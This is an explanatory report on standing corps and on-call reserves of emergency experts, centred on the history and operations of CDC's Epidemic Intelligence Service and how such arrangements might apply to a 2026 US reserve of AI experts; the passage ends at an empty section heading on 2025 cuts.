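# Standing corps of trained experts for emergencies, and whether governments have one for AI

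## What a standing corps is and why it must exist before the crisis

Some governments keep trained experts employed or on call so that they can reach an emergency within days. Such groups exist in public health, disaster medicine, government software and computer security. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered one for artificial intelligence (AI), an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

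Setting up such a group early saves time in a crisis. A government in trouble can usually reach experts quickly, but hiring them, checking their backgrounds and training them to work together takes much longer. Most of that work can be done before a crisis begins. *Building AI surge capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) describes the problem in the United States: "days matter; our hiring system typically takes months."

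### Standing corps, on-call reserve and surge

A standing corps is a group of experts whom a government employs full time before any crisis. They do related work between emergencies and can leave for an emergency at once. An on-call reserve is a group of experts who work elsewhere but whom the government has vetted, trained and enrolled in advance, so it can call them up when needed. A surge is a temporary increase in staff for an emergency, from any source. A corps or a reserve can supply a surge, and an agency that has neither can try to improvise one.

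The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has used all three. It improvised its largest surge in 2014, when Ebola was spreading through West Africa and the agency had no formal pool of trained, on-call responders who could go in large numbers and stay for long. *Establishment of CDC Global Rapid Response Team to Ensure Global Health Security* (Stehling-Ariza, Lefevre and colleagues, 2017) reports that 1,400 people made about 2,000 trips over 21 months. A trip typically lasted 30 days, so staff left at about the time they had got to know the local officials, but longer trips would have left their usual programs short-staffed. Finding, training and sending so many people also strained the agency's personnel systems, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners' Contributions*.

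In June 2015, before the epidemic was over, CDC launched a Global Rapid Response Team. It had a standing corps of 18 dedicated responders, including epidemiologists, logisticians and team leaders, who could leave immediately and stay in the field for up to six months. CDC also enrolled an on-call reserve of more than 400 staff from other parts of the agency, whom it calls "surge staff". Each was on call for two months a year, in months that suited their ordinary work, and their supervisors agreed beforehand to let them go. The monthly roster held at least 50 people, so only a small fraction of the reserve was available on any given day.

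The first of these responders set out two days after Hurricane Matthew hit Haiti in October 2016. The comparison with Ebola makes the new system look a little better than it is, because CDC already had an office in Haiti, some of the responders knew the country from the 2010 earthquake, and the whole response took 31 people on the ground.

A call-up is the formal act, and the legal authority behind it, that moves an expert from ordinary work to an emergency. Within a single agency, a supervisor's consent can be enough. When the expert has another employer, the call-up has to create a new legal relationship. For example, the doctors, nurses and paramedics of a US Disaster Medical Assistance Team serve as intermittent federal employees once the government activates them, according to the medical reference work StatPearls.

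### Seven stages between the first sign and the first arrival

Before an expert can help, somebody has to notice the problem and somebody with authority has to decide to act. The government then has to find the right people, hire them, clear them to see secret material, train them to work together, and send them.

Public health officials already time part of this sequence. Under their 7-1-7 target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one, and respond within another seven. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* reports results for 1,435 events in Thailand. Detection was on time in 85% of events, notification in 73% and response in 83%, but only 50% of events met all three targets. That is close to the product of the three rates (about 52%), so a system can do fairly well at every stage and still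 miss at least one target half the time. A study of five countries, *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, found a similar pattern. Median times were within or close to the target at each stage (six days for detection, zero for notification and eight for response), but only a minority of events met every target.

Noticing an AI emergency takes its own skills. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil and colleagues proposed a government tipline with staff who can recognize an emergency when someone reports one, and suggested placing auditors inside the leading AI companies. They stress that this takes people who can model threats and forecast capabilities as well as people who know machine learning. A reserve does little at this stage because its members are busy with their own jobs until they are called up. A standing corps can do more if its daily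 work includes watching for emergencies.

To find the right people, governments need to know which skills an emergency will require. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that they work this out from a broad set of scenarios, since otherwise they tend to prepare for whichever risk is in the news. A roster also shows which skills are in short supply. When yellow fever broke out in Angola in 2016, CDC searched its roster by language, found too few Portuguese speakers, and sent some fluent Spanish speakers instead.

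US law has a hiring category suited to short stints, the special government employee. The government can appoint these employees, with or without pay, to work no more than 130 days in any 365. They may not take part in matters that affect their own finances, but they face far fewer limits than regular staff on representing outside parties before the government, according to *DOGE* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress.

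A security clearance is permission to see classified information, which a government grants after investigating a person's background. AI crisis work often requires clearances that only US citizens can get, which excludes many of the AI experts in the country. Getting a clearance takes from several months to more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

Training varies widely. *Public health emergency response through field epidemiology training and rapid response teams* describes field epidemiology programs that last one to two years and rapid response teams that receive a short induction, refresher courses and exercises. Many team members are graduates of the longer programs. CDC gave its reservists a one-day orientation, which is enough only for people who already know the work, and then offered monthly sessions.

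A government with a standing corps finds, hires, clears and trains its experts before a crisis. A good on-call reserve also does this in advance, except that the hire may take effect only when members are called up, and their regular employers have to release them for duty. The Institute for Law & AI describes experts who wait on "zero-hour" status after an agency has hired and cleared them. A government that improvises a surge starts all of these steps after the crisis begins.

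### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI system guarding a power grid has begun to ignore attacks, and twelve specialists in the country could work out why. The table gives the number of days each stage takes under four levels of preparation. All the figures are invented.

| Stage | Nothing prepared | A list of names only | Everything except clearances | Fully prepared reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
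| Notice the problem | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Decide to act | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Find people | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hire them | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear them | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Train them together | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Send them | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total days | 150 | 136 | 63 | 3 |

Every column has the same twelve specialists, equally able and willing. Whether they arrive after 3 days or 150 depends on what the government did beforehand.

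The columns in between show the effect of partial preparation. A list of names is easy to compile and announce, but it saves only two weeks out of five months. A government that prepares everything except the clearances still waits nine weeks, because that one stage takes so long. An agency could cut the first column to 100 days by hiring and clearing people at the same time. That is worth doing, but the grid would still be exposed for over three months.

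Even the last column depends on somebody noticing. If the fault goes unseen for 30 days, the fully prepared reserve arrives on day 32.

### Counting the same person twice

The three-day figure also assumes that the specialists are free to come. Some may not be if they have been double counted, meaning that two bodies each count on the same person for the same crisis. This mistake is easy to make because each body's list looks right on its own.

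*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* reports that when local health departments in the United States rehearsed for biological attacks and epidemics, they had trouble even counting their available staff. Nurses and security officers often worked at several institutions, so more than one institution would be relying on the same person. Many departments had plans for extra treatment sites but no staff for them. One participant said they had pop-up tents and beds but nobody to staff them.

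The US military screens its Ready Reserve to avoid counting on people who will be needed in their civilian jobs. The Ready Reserve consists of part-time and former service members who can be mobilized in a war or national emergency. Under the Department of Defense's *Screening the Ready Reserve* (2021), the services screen every member at least once a year. Civilian employers can ask for the removal of people in "key positions", and once the service has verified that the job is essential, it moves those people to a lower category of reserve or discharges them. Conflicts have to be identified early because nobody gets an exemption for a civilian job after a mobilization order. A reservist who is also a civilian employee of the department may not have a wartime assignment to the post he or she already fills. The same screening keeps FBI special agents out of the Ready Reserve, as ROA (2026),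 an association for reservists, explains.

The problem is harder for AI because the people who best understand a failing model may well work for the company that built it, and the company will want to keep them during the emergency. The Institute for Law & AI expects some employers to resist lending staff for this reason, and warns that federal agencies could compete with each other for the same few experts. A yearly screening would at least show how many experts are available when each is counted only once.

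### What it costs to be ready

A government has to pay a standing corps even in years when there is no emergency. The corps can do other useful work in that time, as CDC's team did when it helped other countries assess and build their own outbreak response. For AI, the Institute for Law & AI judges that keeping hundreds of specialists at pay competitive with industry would be prohibitively expensive, and argues that people at the companies and laboratories have the most current knowledge anyway. A reserve costs less per person, but it still needs money for training, exercises and administration, and for some form of retainer if members are to feel obliged to serve.

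Unused skills also fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement, and estimated that people who stop practicing lose half their gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gain in speed after about 13 months. The rate varies a good deal. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners kept about 76% of their gain in speed after a year and about 68% of their reduction in errors, though the second figure has a wide margin of uncertainty. Researchers know least about practiced professionals, the people a reserve would enroll. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few studies designed to isolate decay and sparse data on fully trained doctors.

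Applying any of this to diagnosing a faulty AI model is a stretch, because that work isn't manual. A reservist whose employer pays them to do similar work all week probably keeps the skill. They are more likely to lose familiarity with government procedure and the rest of the team, so exercises need to refresh both. A full-time government expert may know the procedures well but fall behind on the technology.

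A standing corps is also vulnerable to budget cuts because its successes may be hard to see. CDC sent 15 responders to Angola and 7 to the Democratic Republic of the Congo during the 2016 yellow fever outbreaks. The last confirmed case came by August, and the disease spread to no further countries, but nobody can say how much the responders contributed to that. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US disaster spending with election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though they estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. This gives politicians a reason to cut preparedness programs before more visible ones.

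Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think the lesson is wrong. In their national surveys, large majorities of Americans supported spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and ballot measures on prevention passed as often as other measures did. One explanation they offer for the earlier result is that voters seldom hear about preparedness spending, whereas relief comes while the disaster is in the news. The two findings are compatible, because voters can support prevention and still fail to reward a government for work they never heard about. If that explanation is right, a corps that publishes what it does is more likely to survive than one that doesn't.

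However, public approval does not protect a corps that loses its donors. The United Nations Population Fund keeps a roster of specialists in reproductive health and related fields who should be ready to deploy at 48 to 72 hours' notice. Greer, Pai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolution of the humanitarian roster system for sexual and reproductive health* that the Fund deployed 150 of them in 2023 and 75 in 2025, and attribute the fall to funding cuts.

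### What to ask of any corps

A government that announces a "corps" or a "reserve" may have funded any of the arrangements in the table above. Five questions help to identify which one. Who is in it, and who else is counting on the same people? What do they do between emergencies? Who can call them up, and under what legal authority? How soon do they arrive after the first sign of trouble, rather than after they are called? How have they performed in real emergencies, or in exercises if there have been no real ones?

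## The Epidemic Intelligence Service: how it was founded and how it works

The Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) is a standing corps of disease investigators that CDC started in 1951. Its officers serve for two years, learn epidemiology (the study of how diseases spread through populations) mainly by practicing it, and travel to outbreaks when a state or a foreign government asks for help. The EIS had 95 officers in July 2025.

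Alexander Langmuir, the physician who founded the Epidemic Intelligence Service, became CDC's chief epidemiologist in 1949. CDC, then called the Communicable Disease Center, was three years old and had grown out of a wartime program against malaria. Langmuir wanted epidemiologists who could help the states with any infectious disease, but there were hardly any to hire. He recalled in *The Epidemic Intelligence Service of the Center for Disease Control* (1980) that an intensive search had produced two young doctors who were interested but untrained.

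### Germ warfare and the doctors' draft

Langmuir had advised the military on biological warfare since 1947. Soon after the Korean War began in June 1950, the Surgeon General, who heads the Public Health Service, appointed him to a civil defense committee on the subject. Langmuir then wrote two articles to persuade doctors and the public to take biological warfare seriously.

The first article, published in 1951, was based on laboratory accidents. People had caught diseases, including some normally spread by insect bites, by breathing the air in a building where someone was working with the germs. If an accident could make the air of a whole laboratory infectious, an enemy could deliberately do the same to any building, or to a city with a cloud of fine particles. Langmuir and Justin Andrews, CDC's deputy director, wrote the second article, "Biological Warfare Defense", which was published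 in 1952 and named the new EIS in its subtitle. In *Early publications on BW theory*, Langmuir described it as a plea, in the plainest terms he could manage, for "a small measure of intelligent preparedness".

A germ attack would at first look like an ordinary outbreak. At a CDC-sponsored conference in April 1951, Robert Flinn of the Federal Civil Defense Administration told state epidemiologists that the first proof of an attack might well be the patients, and called for mobile teams to investigate. Langmuir made a similar case for a corps, saying that any defense needed trained epidemiologists "available for call at a moment's notice anywhere in the country" (quoted in Drexler 2002, *Bioterror*).

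Langmuir could justify the corps without showing that an attack was likely, because the country already had too few epidemiologists for everyday disease. Even a slight chance of biological warfare made the shortage more serious, and the officers he trained would be useful even if no attack ever came. The corps was funded with money officially meant for other purposes, though accounts of its source differ. Kelsey (2006), in *Bright, Aggressive, and Abrasive*, a history of the corps, writes that "germ warfare" funds supported the EIS while its officers worked on natural outbreaks. Langmuir recalled that all the money came from programs against particular diseases and that none of it was specifically for training.

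*Preemptive biopreparedness* (Fee and Brown, 2001) describes Langmuir as using the anxieties of the time to revitalize CDC. That seems fair, though he also believed in the threat. When he reread both articles about 40 years later, he found nothing to retract. He also admitted that the articles had no lasting effect on civil defense, which withered. The EIS survived, presumably because the states kept having outbreaks. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, credits CDC's growth in the 1950s to its laboratory services and quick help in outbreaks as well as to worries about biological warfare.

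Fear of germ warfare helps explain why officials approved the corps. The war also brought recruits, because a draft of doctors was due to begin in July 1951 and service at CDC counted toward the obligation. In September 1950, after a year of almost no interest, Langmuir received a series of applications in a single week. He wrote to medical schools and hospital departments for more, and the first class of 22 physicians and one sanitary engineer reported for duty in Atlanta in July 1951.

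CDC still had to settle a dispute with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose scientists had investigated epidemics for half a century. CDC asked whether NIH would answer every state's request for help. "Certainly not," NIH officials replied. "Only the interesting ones." The two agencies agreed that whichever received a request would tell the other before sending anyone. CDC had secured its role by promising to answer every request, and Langmuir built the corps around that promise.

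### How an officer gets to an outbreak

Selection takes a long time, but CDC completes it well before anybody needs the officers. Classes start in July, and CDC took applications for the class of 2027 between March and June 2026, more than a year ahead. According to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026), 340 people applied for the 47 places in the class of 2025. The successful candidates were 23 scientists with doctorates, 15 physicians, five veterinarians, three pharmacists and a nurse. The class of 2026 has 40 officers.

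Langmuir used to finish the selection by telling good candidates about the drawbacks. They would always be on call, would have little chance to practice clinical medicine for two years, and could not negotiate where they would live before accepting. Many chose the armed forces instead, so the warning was a simple way to find out who would go when called.

New officers start with a course that lasts about a month. Most early recruits were doctors used to treating one patient at a time, and the course taught them to think of a whole population as the patient. They worked through past epidemics as case studies and studied a lot of statistics. Langmuir had officers with only a year's experience lead the classes, because he thought people learn more from a colleague slightly ahead of them than from a senior one. These teachers spent three weeks beforehand reworking every problem. Langmuir left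 out lectures on how CDC was organized, since recruits would learn that on the job.

Officers then go to a two-year post. They state their preferences, and CDC matches them with places that want them. Of the 95 officers in July 2025, 53 worked at CDC offices and 42 worked in state, local and tribal health departments or with other partners. These posts are the corps' ordinary work between emergencies. Many officers learn from them how a health department runs before they have to help one in a crisis.

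When an outbreak is too much for a state to handle, CDC can send a team only if the state asks. In 1951 Langmuir asked each state to name one person to make these requests, a role that eventually became that of state epidemiologist. Langmuir charged nothing for the help and left all decisions about controlling the disease to the state, so a health department had little reason to delay a request out of fear of a bill or a federal takeover.

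CDC then chooses officers and releases them from their posts. Under the original rules, any officer could be called away "on the orders of the Surgeon General", and Langmuir expected this to happen to each officer more than once a year. Some of the state officials and university consultants who hosted officers resented the rule, but he rarely relaxed it. The rule solves much of the double-counting problem, because hosts know from the start that CDC has first claim on their officers. It would help less in an epidemic that struck every state at once, when CDC could take officers away just as their hosts needed them most.

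On the day of the request, CDC sends a short notice, the Epidemic Aid Memorandum, to everyone who needs to know about the investigation. Langmuir introduced the memorandum during the truce with NIH. It first went to a handful of readers, but soon had more than 200. These investigations are now called "Epi-Aids".

Langmuir wrote that state health officers "were astounded" to find an epidemiologist in their office the next morning, or even the same day. He was recalling a program he had founded and gave no figures, but such speed is plausible because the epidemiologists were already on the payroll and had agreed to travel.

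An officer in the field may have only a few months' experience, so supervision is very important. Langmuir borrowed the system of a teaching hospital, where a junior doctor is responsible for the patient and senior doctors guide the treatment. During an investigation, officers talked regularly with specialists at CDC, who questioned them closely about it. Kelsey quotes a veteran of the program who found the tone "supportive, not authoritarian." Langmuir kept these conversations separate from the chain of command so that officers and specialists could share facts and ideas freely, though orders still had to go through the chain.

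Over two years, officers must investigate outbreaks, report to the state, analyze health data, evaluate a system for reporting disease, give talks and write papers for scientific journals. Every spring they present their work at a conference in Atlanta. In Langmuir's time, each officer spoke for ten minutes and then took ten minutes of questions, which he called "often relentlessly critical."

It is hard to say how many investigations the corps carries out. Kelsey reports more than 200 calls for help in 1952, and Drexler gives a figure of 800 to 1,000 field investigations a year around 2001. For fiscal year 2025, CDC describes a sample of four:

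- measles in a Texas community with low vaccination rates
- severe reactions, some of them fatal, to an injected antibiotic in Alabama
- an outbreak involving new drugs in Maryland
- a mass exposure to bats, and so possibly to rabies, at a lodge in Grand Teton National Park

CDC appears to number its Epi-Aids in order, and the highest number in the sample is 11. Drexler's much larger figure probably includes investigations that officers carried out where they were posted, without a formal request, so the difference does not mean the work has collapsed since 2001.

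### Tracing polio to a vaccine in 1955

The young corps made its reputation with the Cutter incident. On April 12, 1955, scientists announced that a large field trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had succeeded. The vaccine contained poliovirus that manufacturers had treated with formaldehyde so that it could no longer infect anyone but would still produce immunity. The government licensed six manufacturers, including Cutter Laboratories of California, and released their first batches within days.

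The Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955) and the corps' own account of that year give the dates.

| Date in 1955 | Days since first report | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 25 | 0 | A report arrives of a Chicago child paralyzed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine |
| April 26 | 1 | Five similar reports arrive from California |
| April 27 | 2 | The Surgeon General asks Cutter to recall all its vaccine, and the company does so |
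| April 28 | 3 | The Surgeon General sets up a Poliomyelitis Surveillance Unit at CDC |
| May 1 | 6 | The unit starts sending regular reports to the states |
| May 7 | 12 | The Surgeon General recommends suspending polio vaccination nationwide |
| May 13 | 18 | The government begins releasing vaccine again under stricter rules |
| June 10 | 46 | The Public Health Service delivers its technical report |

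The dates suggest that Cutter was already under suspicion when the surveillance began, although Schultz and Schaffner (2015), in *Alexander Duncan Langmuir*, write that Langmuir's staff traced the cases to Cutter within days. The Surgeon General ordered the surveillance a day after requesting the recall, when he had only six cases to go on. Those cases were enough to suspect Cutter because some of the children lived in places with no other known polio, the interval between injection and illness pointed to the vaccine, and paralysis tended to start near the injection site. The officers then had to establish whether the suspicion was right, how many more people would fall ill, and whether the other manufacturers' vaccine was safe. The last question was urgent because doctors and clinics had given over four million injections by May 7.

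The unit could start quickly because its staff already worked for CDC. Its chief, Neal Nathanson, was an EIS officer. *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall) reports that 42 officers either moved to polio full time or stood ready to investigate cases: 29 physicians, six statisticians, four nurses and three veterinarians. The Public Health Service had also made plans with states and laboratories to track polio that season before anything went wrong. CDC's *Poliomyelitis Surveillance Report No. 25* came out on June 1, 1955, so the unit was producing nearly one report a day. The report listed the home telephone numbers of Nathanson, Langmuir and two colleagues.

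The unit counted a case only if the state's polio officer had classified it as genuine and supplied at least the patient's county, age and sex, the dates of injection and first symptoms, whether there was paralysis, and who had made the vaccine. The officers soon had to count relatives of vaccinated children too, and then other people in the community, because the virus was spreading from the children to unvaccinated people.

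By late May they could compare the manufacturers. Within a month of vaccination, polio had developed in 69 of about 409,000 people who received Cutter vaccine and in 44 of nearly five million who received other makers' vaccine. The rate for Cutter was about 19 times as high.

This comparison could mislead, since the companies had supplied different parts of the country and the polio season had already begun in some of them. The officers therefore used each area's median polio rate over the previous five years to estimate how many cases would have occurred by coincidence among first and second graders in the school clinics. They could not use unvaccinated children for comparison, because almost every child of the same age in those areas had been vaccinated. For Cutter they expected five cases and found 35. For Eli Lilly, whose vaccine had gone to about eight times as many of these children,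 they expected 24 and found 29, a difference that chance could explain.

Other evidence also pointed to live virus in the vaccine. Paralysis began between five and 20 days after a Cutter injection, with a median of nine, much as it did in monkeys that researchers had injected with poliovirus. In 43 of the 55 cases with complete records, it began in the injected limb. Contamination evidently varied widely between batches. Two batches used in Idaho accounted for 67 cases among 44,000 injections, about ten times the rate for the other Cutter batches that caused illness in school clinics. Two further school batches caused no known cases.

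The officers also tried to forecast the size of the outbreak. On April 27, when six cases were known, some epidemiologists predicted 100, 200 or even 500 cases among vaccinated children, and there were eventually 79. In mid-May they predicted 100 or more among family members, and there were 105. Schultz and Schaffner quote a former CDC director who praised the "great accuracy" of these forecasts, but only the second was accurate.

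By late October the unit had accepted 204 cases linked to Cutter vaccine, 11 of them fatal. The unit warned that the number would change, and later counts are higher. CDC's *Timeline* gives 260, and *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributes over 250 to the company's vaccine. Another company's vaccine may also have caused cases. The officers found several cases in Maryland linked to one batch from Wyeth Laboratories and thought coincidence unlikely, although laboratories never found live virus in that batch. Wyeth withdrew what was left of it.

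The government recalled the vaccine and changed its safety rules. It had been asking manufacturers for records only of the batches they wanted to sell, not those they had thrown away, so it could not see how often the formaldehyde treatment was failing. The new rules required more sensitive tests for live virus. EIS officers kept tracking cases by batch number and found no further dangerous batches that year. They also helped about 20 states assess whether the vaccine worked. In upstate New York, unvaccinated children were about five times as likely to develop paralytic polio as vaccinated ones.

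In this case the Surgeon General acted almost at once, but EIS officers cannot make anyone act on their findings. In the late 1970s Karen Starko, an EIS officer posted to Arizona's health department, investigated seven cases of Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness that children sometimes develop after flu or chickenpox. She noticed that the sick children had taken more aspirin than others. According to Kelsey, studies in Ohio and Michigan confirmed the link in less than a year, and CDC first reported it in 1980. The aspirin industry fought the finding and did not put warnings on its products until 1986, after which cases fell sharply.

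### The alumni as an informal reserve

Most officers leave the corps after two years, but CDC says that about 90% of graduates continue in jobs related to public health. By February 2026 the EIS had 4,175 alumni. CDC says that alumni hold more than a third of the country's state epidemiologist posts. As a result, the person who asks CDC for help has often been an EIS officer.

Langmuir meant the graduates to be a reserve. He invited them back to the spring conference every year and usually managed to pay their expenses, because he thought they would be better prepared for a national emergency if they kept up with the field and knew each other. In 1980 he counted 979 graduates. He thought the 267 in federal, state and local government would "form a disciplined cadre" in a disaster, and that the vast majority of the other 712 would come if called. Even graduates in private practice were useful,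 because they often reported the first cases of a new epidemic.

The alumni fall well short of an on-call reserve. Being an alumnus creates no duty to serve, and Langmuir described no agreement with employers to release people. The figure of 4,175 includes everyone since 1951, many of whom must have retired or died. The best-placed alumni are also the least available, since a state epidemiologist will be busy with the state's own response. Alumni are probably more useful as contacts who already know how the system works than as extra staff.

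Other countries have copied the program. Kelsey counted similar ones in 20 countries by 2006. Schultz and Schaffner reported in 2015 that CDC had supported 48 two-year programs covering 60 countries, with more than 3,000 graduates, many of them in leading posts at health ministries and the World Health Organization. Like the EIS, these programs teach people by having them investigate real outbreaks. They give a country its own investigators, who can start work without waiting for a team from Atlanta. An international network of the programs now accredits its members, and CDC put the EIS through that review in 2016 and 2023.

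## The Epidemic Intelligence Service in large emergencies and under the cuts of 2025

Langmuir had used the threat of a germ attack to justify the corps, and one came 50 years after he founded it. In September and October 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. The EIS was already responding to the terrorist attacks of September 11. On September 14 CDC had sent 34 officers to New York City, where most of them monitored emergency rooms around the clock. Across both emergencies, CDC (2002) counted 136 officers, or 93% of the corps, who went to help a state or local health department at least once between September 11 and late January. More than 40 of them went twice.

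### The anthrax letters of 2001

On October 4 Florida's health department confirmed that a 63-year-old photo editor had inhalational anthrax, the form caught by breathing in spores. CDC sent 15 epidemiologists and laboratory researchers, who at first assumed he had caught it naturally, according to California Healthline's *New York Times Profiles CDC's Early Response to Anthrax*.

*First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* (Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues, 2002) describes how the investigators found the source. They retraced the man's movements over the previous 60 days and took samples wherever he had been. All 44 samples from outside his workplace tested negative. On October 5 they took 12 samples at the workplace and found anthrax in two, from his computer keyboard and his mailbox. Co-workers remembered him holding a letter with white powder on it close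 to his face on September 19. The team swabbed the noses of about 1,000 people who had been in the building and found spores in two, both of whom handled mail. On October 8, four days after the diagnosis, the team began offering antibiotics to the 1,114 people who had recently spent more than an hour there.

CDC reached other places about as fast. Ivan Walks, who ran the health department in Washington, D.C., said the agency's staff "showed up within 24 hours" of his call. One of the officers who went there, Jim Hayslett, spent 16 weeks in the area and counseled 5,000 postal workers. The Texas health department, where he was regularly posted, had to do without him during that time.

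*Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) summarizes the national investigation, which found 22 cases, five of them fatal. Twenty of the patients had handled mail or been at a workplace that received contaminated mail. Anthrax bacteria from four letters, 17 patient specimens and 106 environmental samples were genetically indistinguishable, and the letters were mailed in two batches, in mid-September and on October 9. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics. No one who started them at a suspected site is known to have developed anthrax afterwards, though the investigators could only estimate how many would have fallen ill without the drugs.

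CDC's worst mistake was to assume that sealed envelopes posed little risk, so it recommended antibiotics only for people who had been exposed to an opened letter. When Senate staff opened one on October 15, they received antibiotics promptly, but the workers at the Washington postal center that had sorted it did not. High-speed sorting machines had probably forced spores into the air. Five mail workers in the Washington area developed inhalational anthrax, and two of them died. According to GAO, the Postal Service had relied on the health agencies to judge the danger, and those agencies believed it was minimal until CDC confirmed cases among postal employees.

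Even a correct judgment on October 15 would have come very late, since four of the five fell ill the next day. Investigators could have learned earlier that sealed mail was dangerous from two New Jersey postal workers who developed skin anthrax in late September, but doctors did not diagnose it until October 18. CDC had plenty of experience with anthrax. *Epidemiologic Responses to Anthrax Outbreaks* (Bales, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2002) lists 49 investigations since 1950, but most of those that found anthrax took place on farms or in textile mills, and no published research described spores in the mail.

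The corps also could not run a national response. CDC eventually sent more than 350 employees to the six affected areas, with EIS officers on most of the teams, according to GAO's *Public Health Response to Anthrax Incidents of 2001* (2003). State and local officials generally found this help effective. At headquarters, CDC worked from an improvised operations center in an auditorium. It had no national list of outside anthrax experts and had not collected the relevant research, so its advice came out slowly. No group was responsible for analyzing all the incoming data. Laboratories around the country had to test more than 120,000 samples, most of them from the environment rather than patients.

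Some of the delays came from steps that officials could have completed before the crisis. One health department could not use the doctors, nurses and epidemiologists who offered to help because it had no system for checking their credentials. Officials in another area lacked the security clearances they needed to get details about the spores from the FBI.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2016

CDC had a team in Guinea within a week of the first report of Ebola on March 23, 2014. Frieden and Damon (2015), in *Ebola in West Africa*, write that all 158 EIS officers eventually worked on the epidemic, some abroad and some in the United States. Frieden was CDC's director at the time, so this is the agency's own account, but he and Damon admit that for months the disease spread faster than CDC or anyone else responded.

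The first team was too small to stop an epidemic in three countries, and sending more people took time. CDC activated its emergency operations center on July 9, more than three months after the first report. Robinson, Sheridan and colleagues recall in *Safe and Effective Deployment of Personnel to Support the Ebola Response* that their initial task was to get 50 people into the field within 30 days. At the peak, CDC kept well over 200 people in the field every day, more than the entire EIS. EIS officers made up only about 5% of the 3,000 or more CDC staff who took part at home or abroad.

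In the field, CDC's epidemiologists found cases, traced patients' contacts, and trained local staff to do the same. In October 2014 they helped Liberia start isolating and treating patients quickly in remote areas. According to Frieden and Damon, this halved the time it took to control an outbreak and doubled the survival rate. These figures compare later outbreaks with earlier ones, and more treatment centers were opening in the same period, so the new strategy may not explain all of the improvement.

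CDC's modelers estimated that each month of delay would roughly triple the number of cases at the peak. They also estimated that the epidemic would decline once about 70% of patients were effectively isolated and the dead were buried safely. Investigators could find the patients, but isolating them and burying the dead safely required beds, nurses, laboratories and burial teams. The US military sent 3,000 people to help with logistics, training and laboratories, and the African Union sent nearly 1,000 health workers and other staff.

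Nigeria had a much smaller outbreak, which began when a traveler brought Ebola to Lagos in July 2014. CDC experts arrived within 72 hours. In the first week, 13 people from Nigeria's own field epidemiology program joined them, followed by 40 doctors trained by the program, which was modeled on the EIS. Managers and staff also came from the national campaign against polio. Together they identified more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check on them. The traveler's infection led to 19 more cases in two cities before the outbreak ended.

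CDC also made a mistake in the United States that resembled the one about sealed envelopes. Two nurses caught Ebola from a patient, and the second took a commercial flight before she was diagnosed. Frieden and Damon concede that CDC should have classified her exposure as high-risk, which would have kept her off the plane.

### COVID-19

CDC again responded quickly at the start of COVID-19. On January 21, 2020, Washington State asked for help with the first US case, a traveler who had returned from China, and CDC sent a team the same day, according to *CDC Deployments to State, Tribal, Local, and Territorial Health Departments for COVID-19*.

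CDC's best-known failure of the next few weeks was the diagnostic test it sent to state laboratories in early February. The test gave unreliable results, and most of the laboratories had to keep sending samples to Atlanta for much of the month. The field investigators had not made the test, but they depended on it because they could not trace the contacts of undiagnosed patients.

The epidemic soon became too large for any corps of this size. The United States passed a million confirmed cases in late April 2020. In Nigeria, the response to 20 Ebola cases had taken about 950 home visits per case. COVID-19 did not require as much work per case, but even one phone call per case would have meant more than 6,000 calls for each of 150 officers.

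At that scale, investigators are more useful studying how the disease is spreading than pursuing individual cases. An officer who works out why infections are rising in one county or workplace can improve the advice that thousands of local staff give. CDC did some of this. In March it set up a section to support health departments, and its specialists went to counties where cases were rising quickly and evaluated local contact tracing. It is unclear how many of them were EIS officers. The contact tracers, tests and hospital beds still had to come from elsewhere.

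### Evidence that the corps makes a difference

The corps' speed is easier to document than its effect on outbreaks. A direct test would compare similar outbreaks with and without EIS officers, but the available studies don't do this. *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (Winquist et al., 2022) examined careers and found that alumni had held 52% of the leadership posts it covered, including four of 12 CDC directorships. *Field epidemiology training programs contribute to COVID-19 preparedness and response globally* (Hu, Fontaine et al., 2022) surveyed programs around the world on what their trainees and graduates were doing about COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, which cannot show how many infections they prevented.

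The closest thing to a comparison comes from Kambia, a district of about 344,000 people in Sierra Leone. Kambia had three disease surveillance officers when Ebola arrived in September 2014, and it added more on four occasions as cases kept rising. *Impact of Increasing the Number of Ebola Surveillance Officers* (Sandi, Barrie and colleagues, 2017) reviews these increases. The officers were local officials, not EIS members, and their effect is hard to isolate because the rest of the Ebola response was growing during the same months.

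A fair test of the EIS would be difficult because states tend to ask for help with outbreaks that are already going badly, so simply comparing outbreaks with and without EIS help could make the officers look harmful. The best evidence is still individual cases such as the Florida one, where investigators found the source in a few days and people at risk received antibiotics as a result.

### Dismissal notices and reversals in 2025

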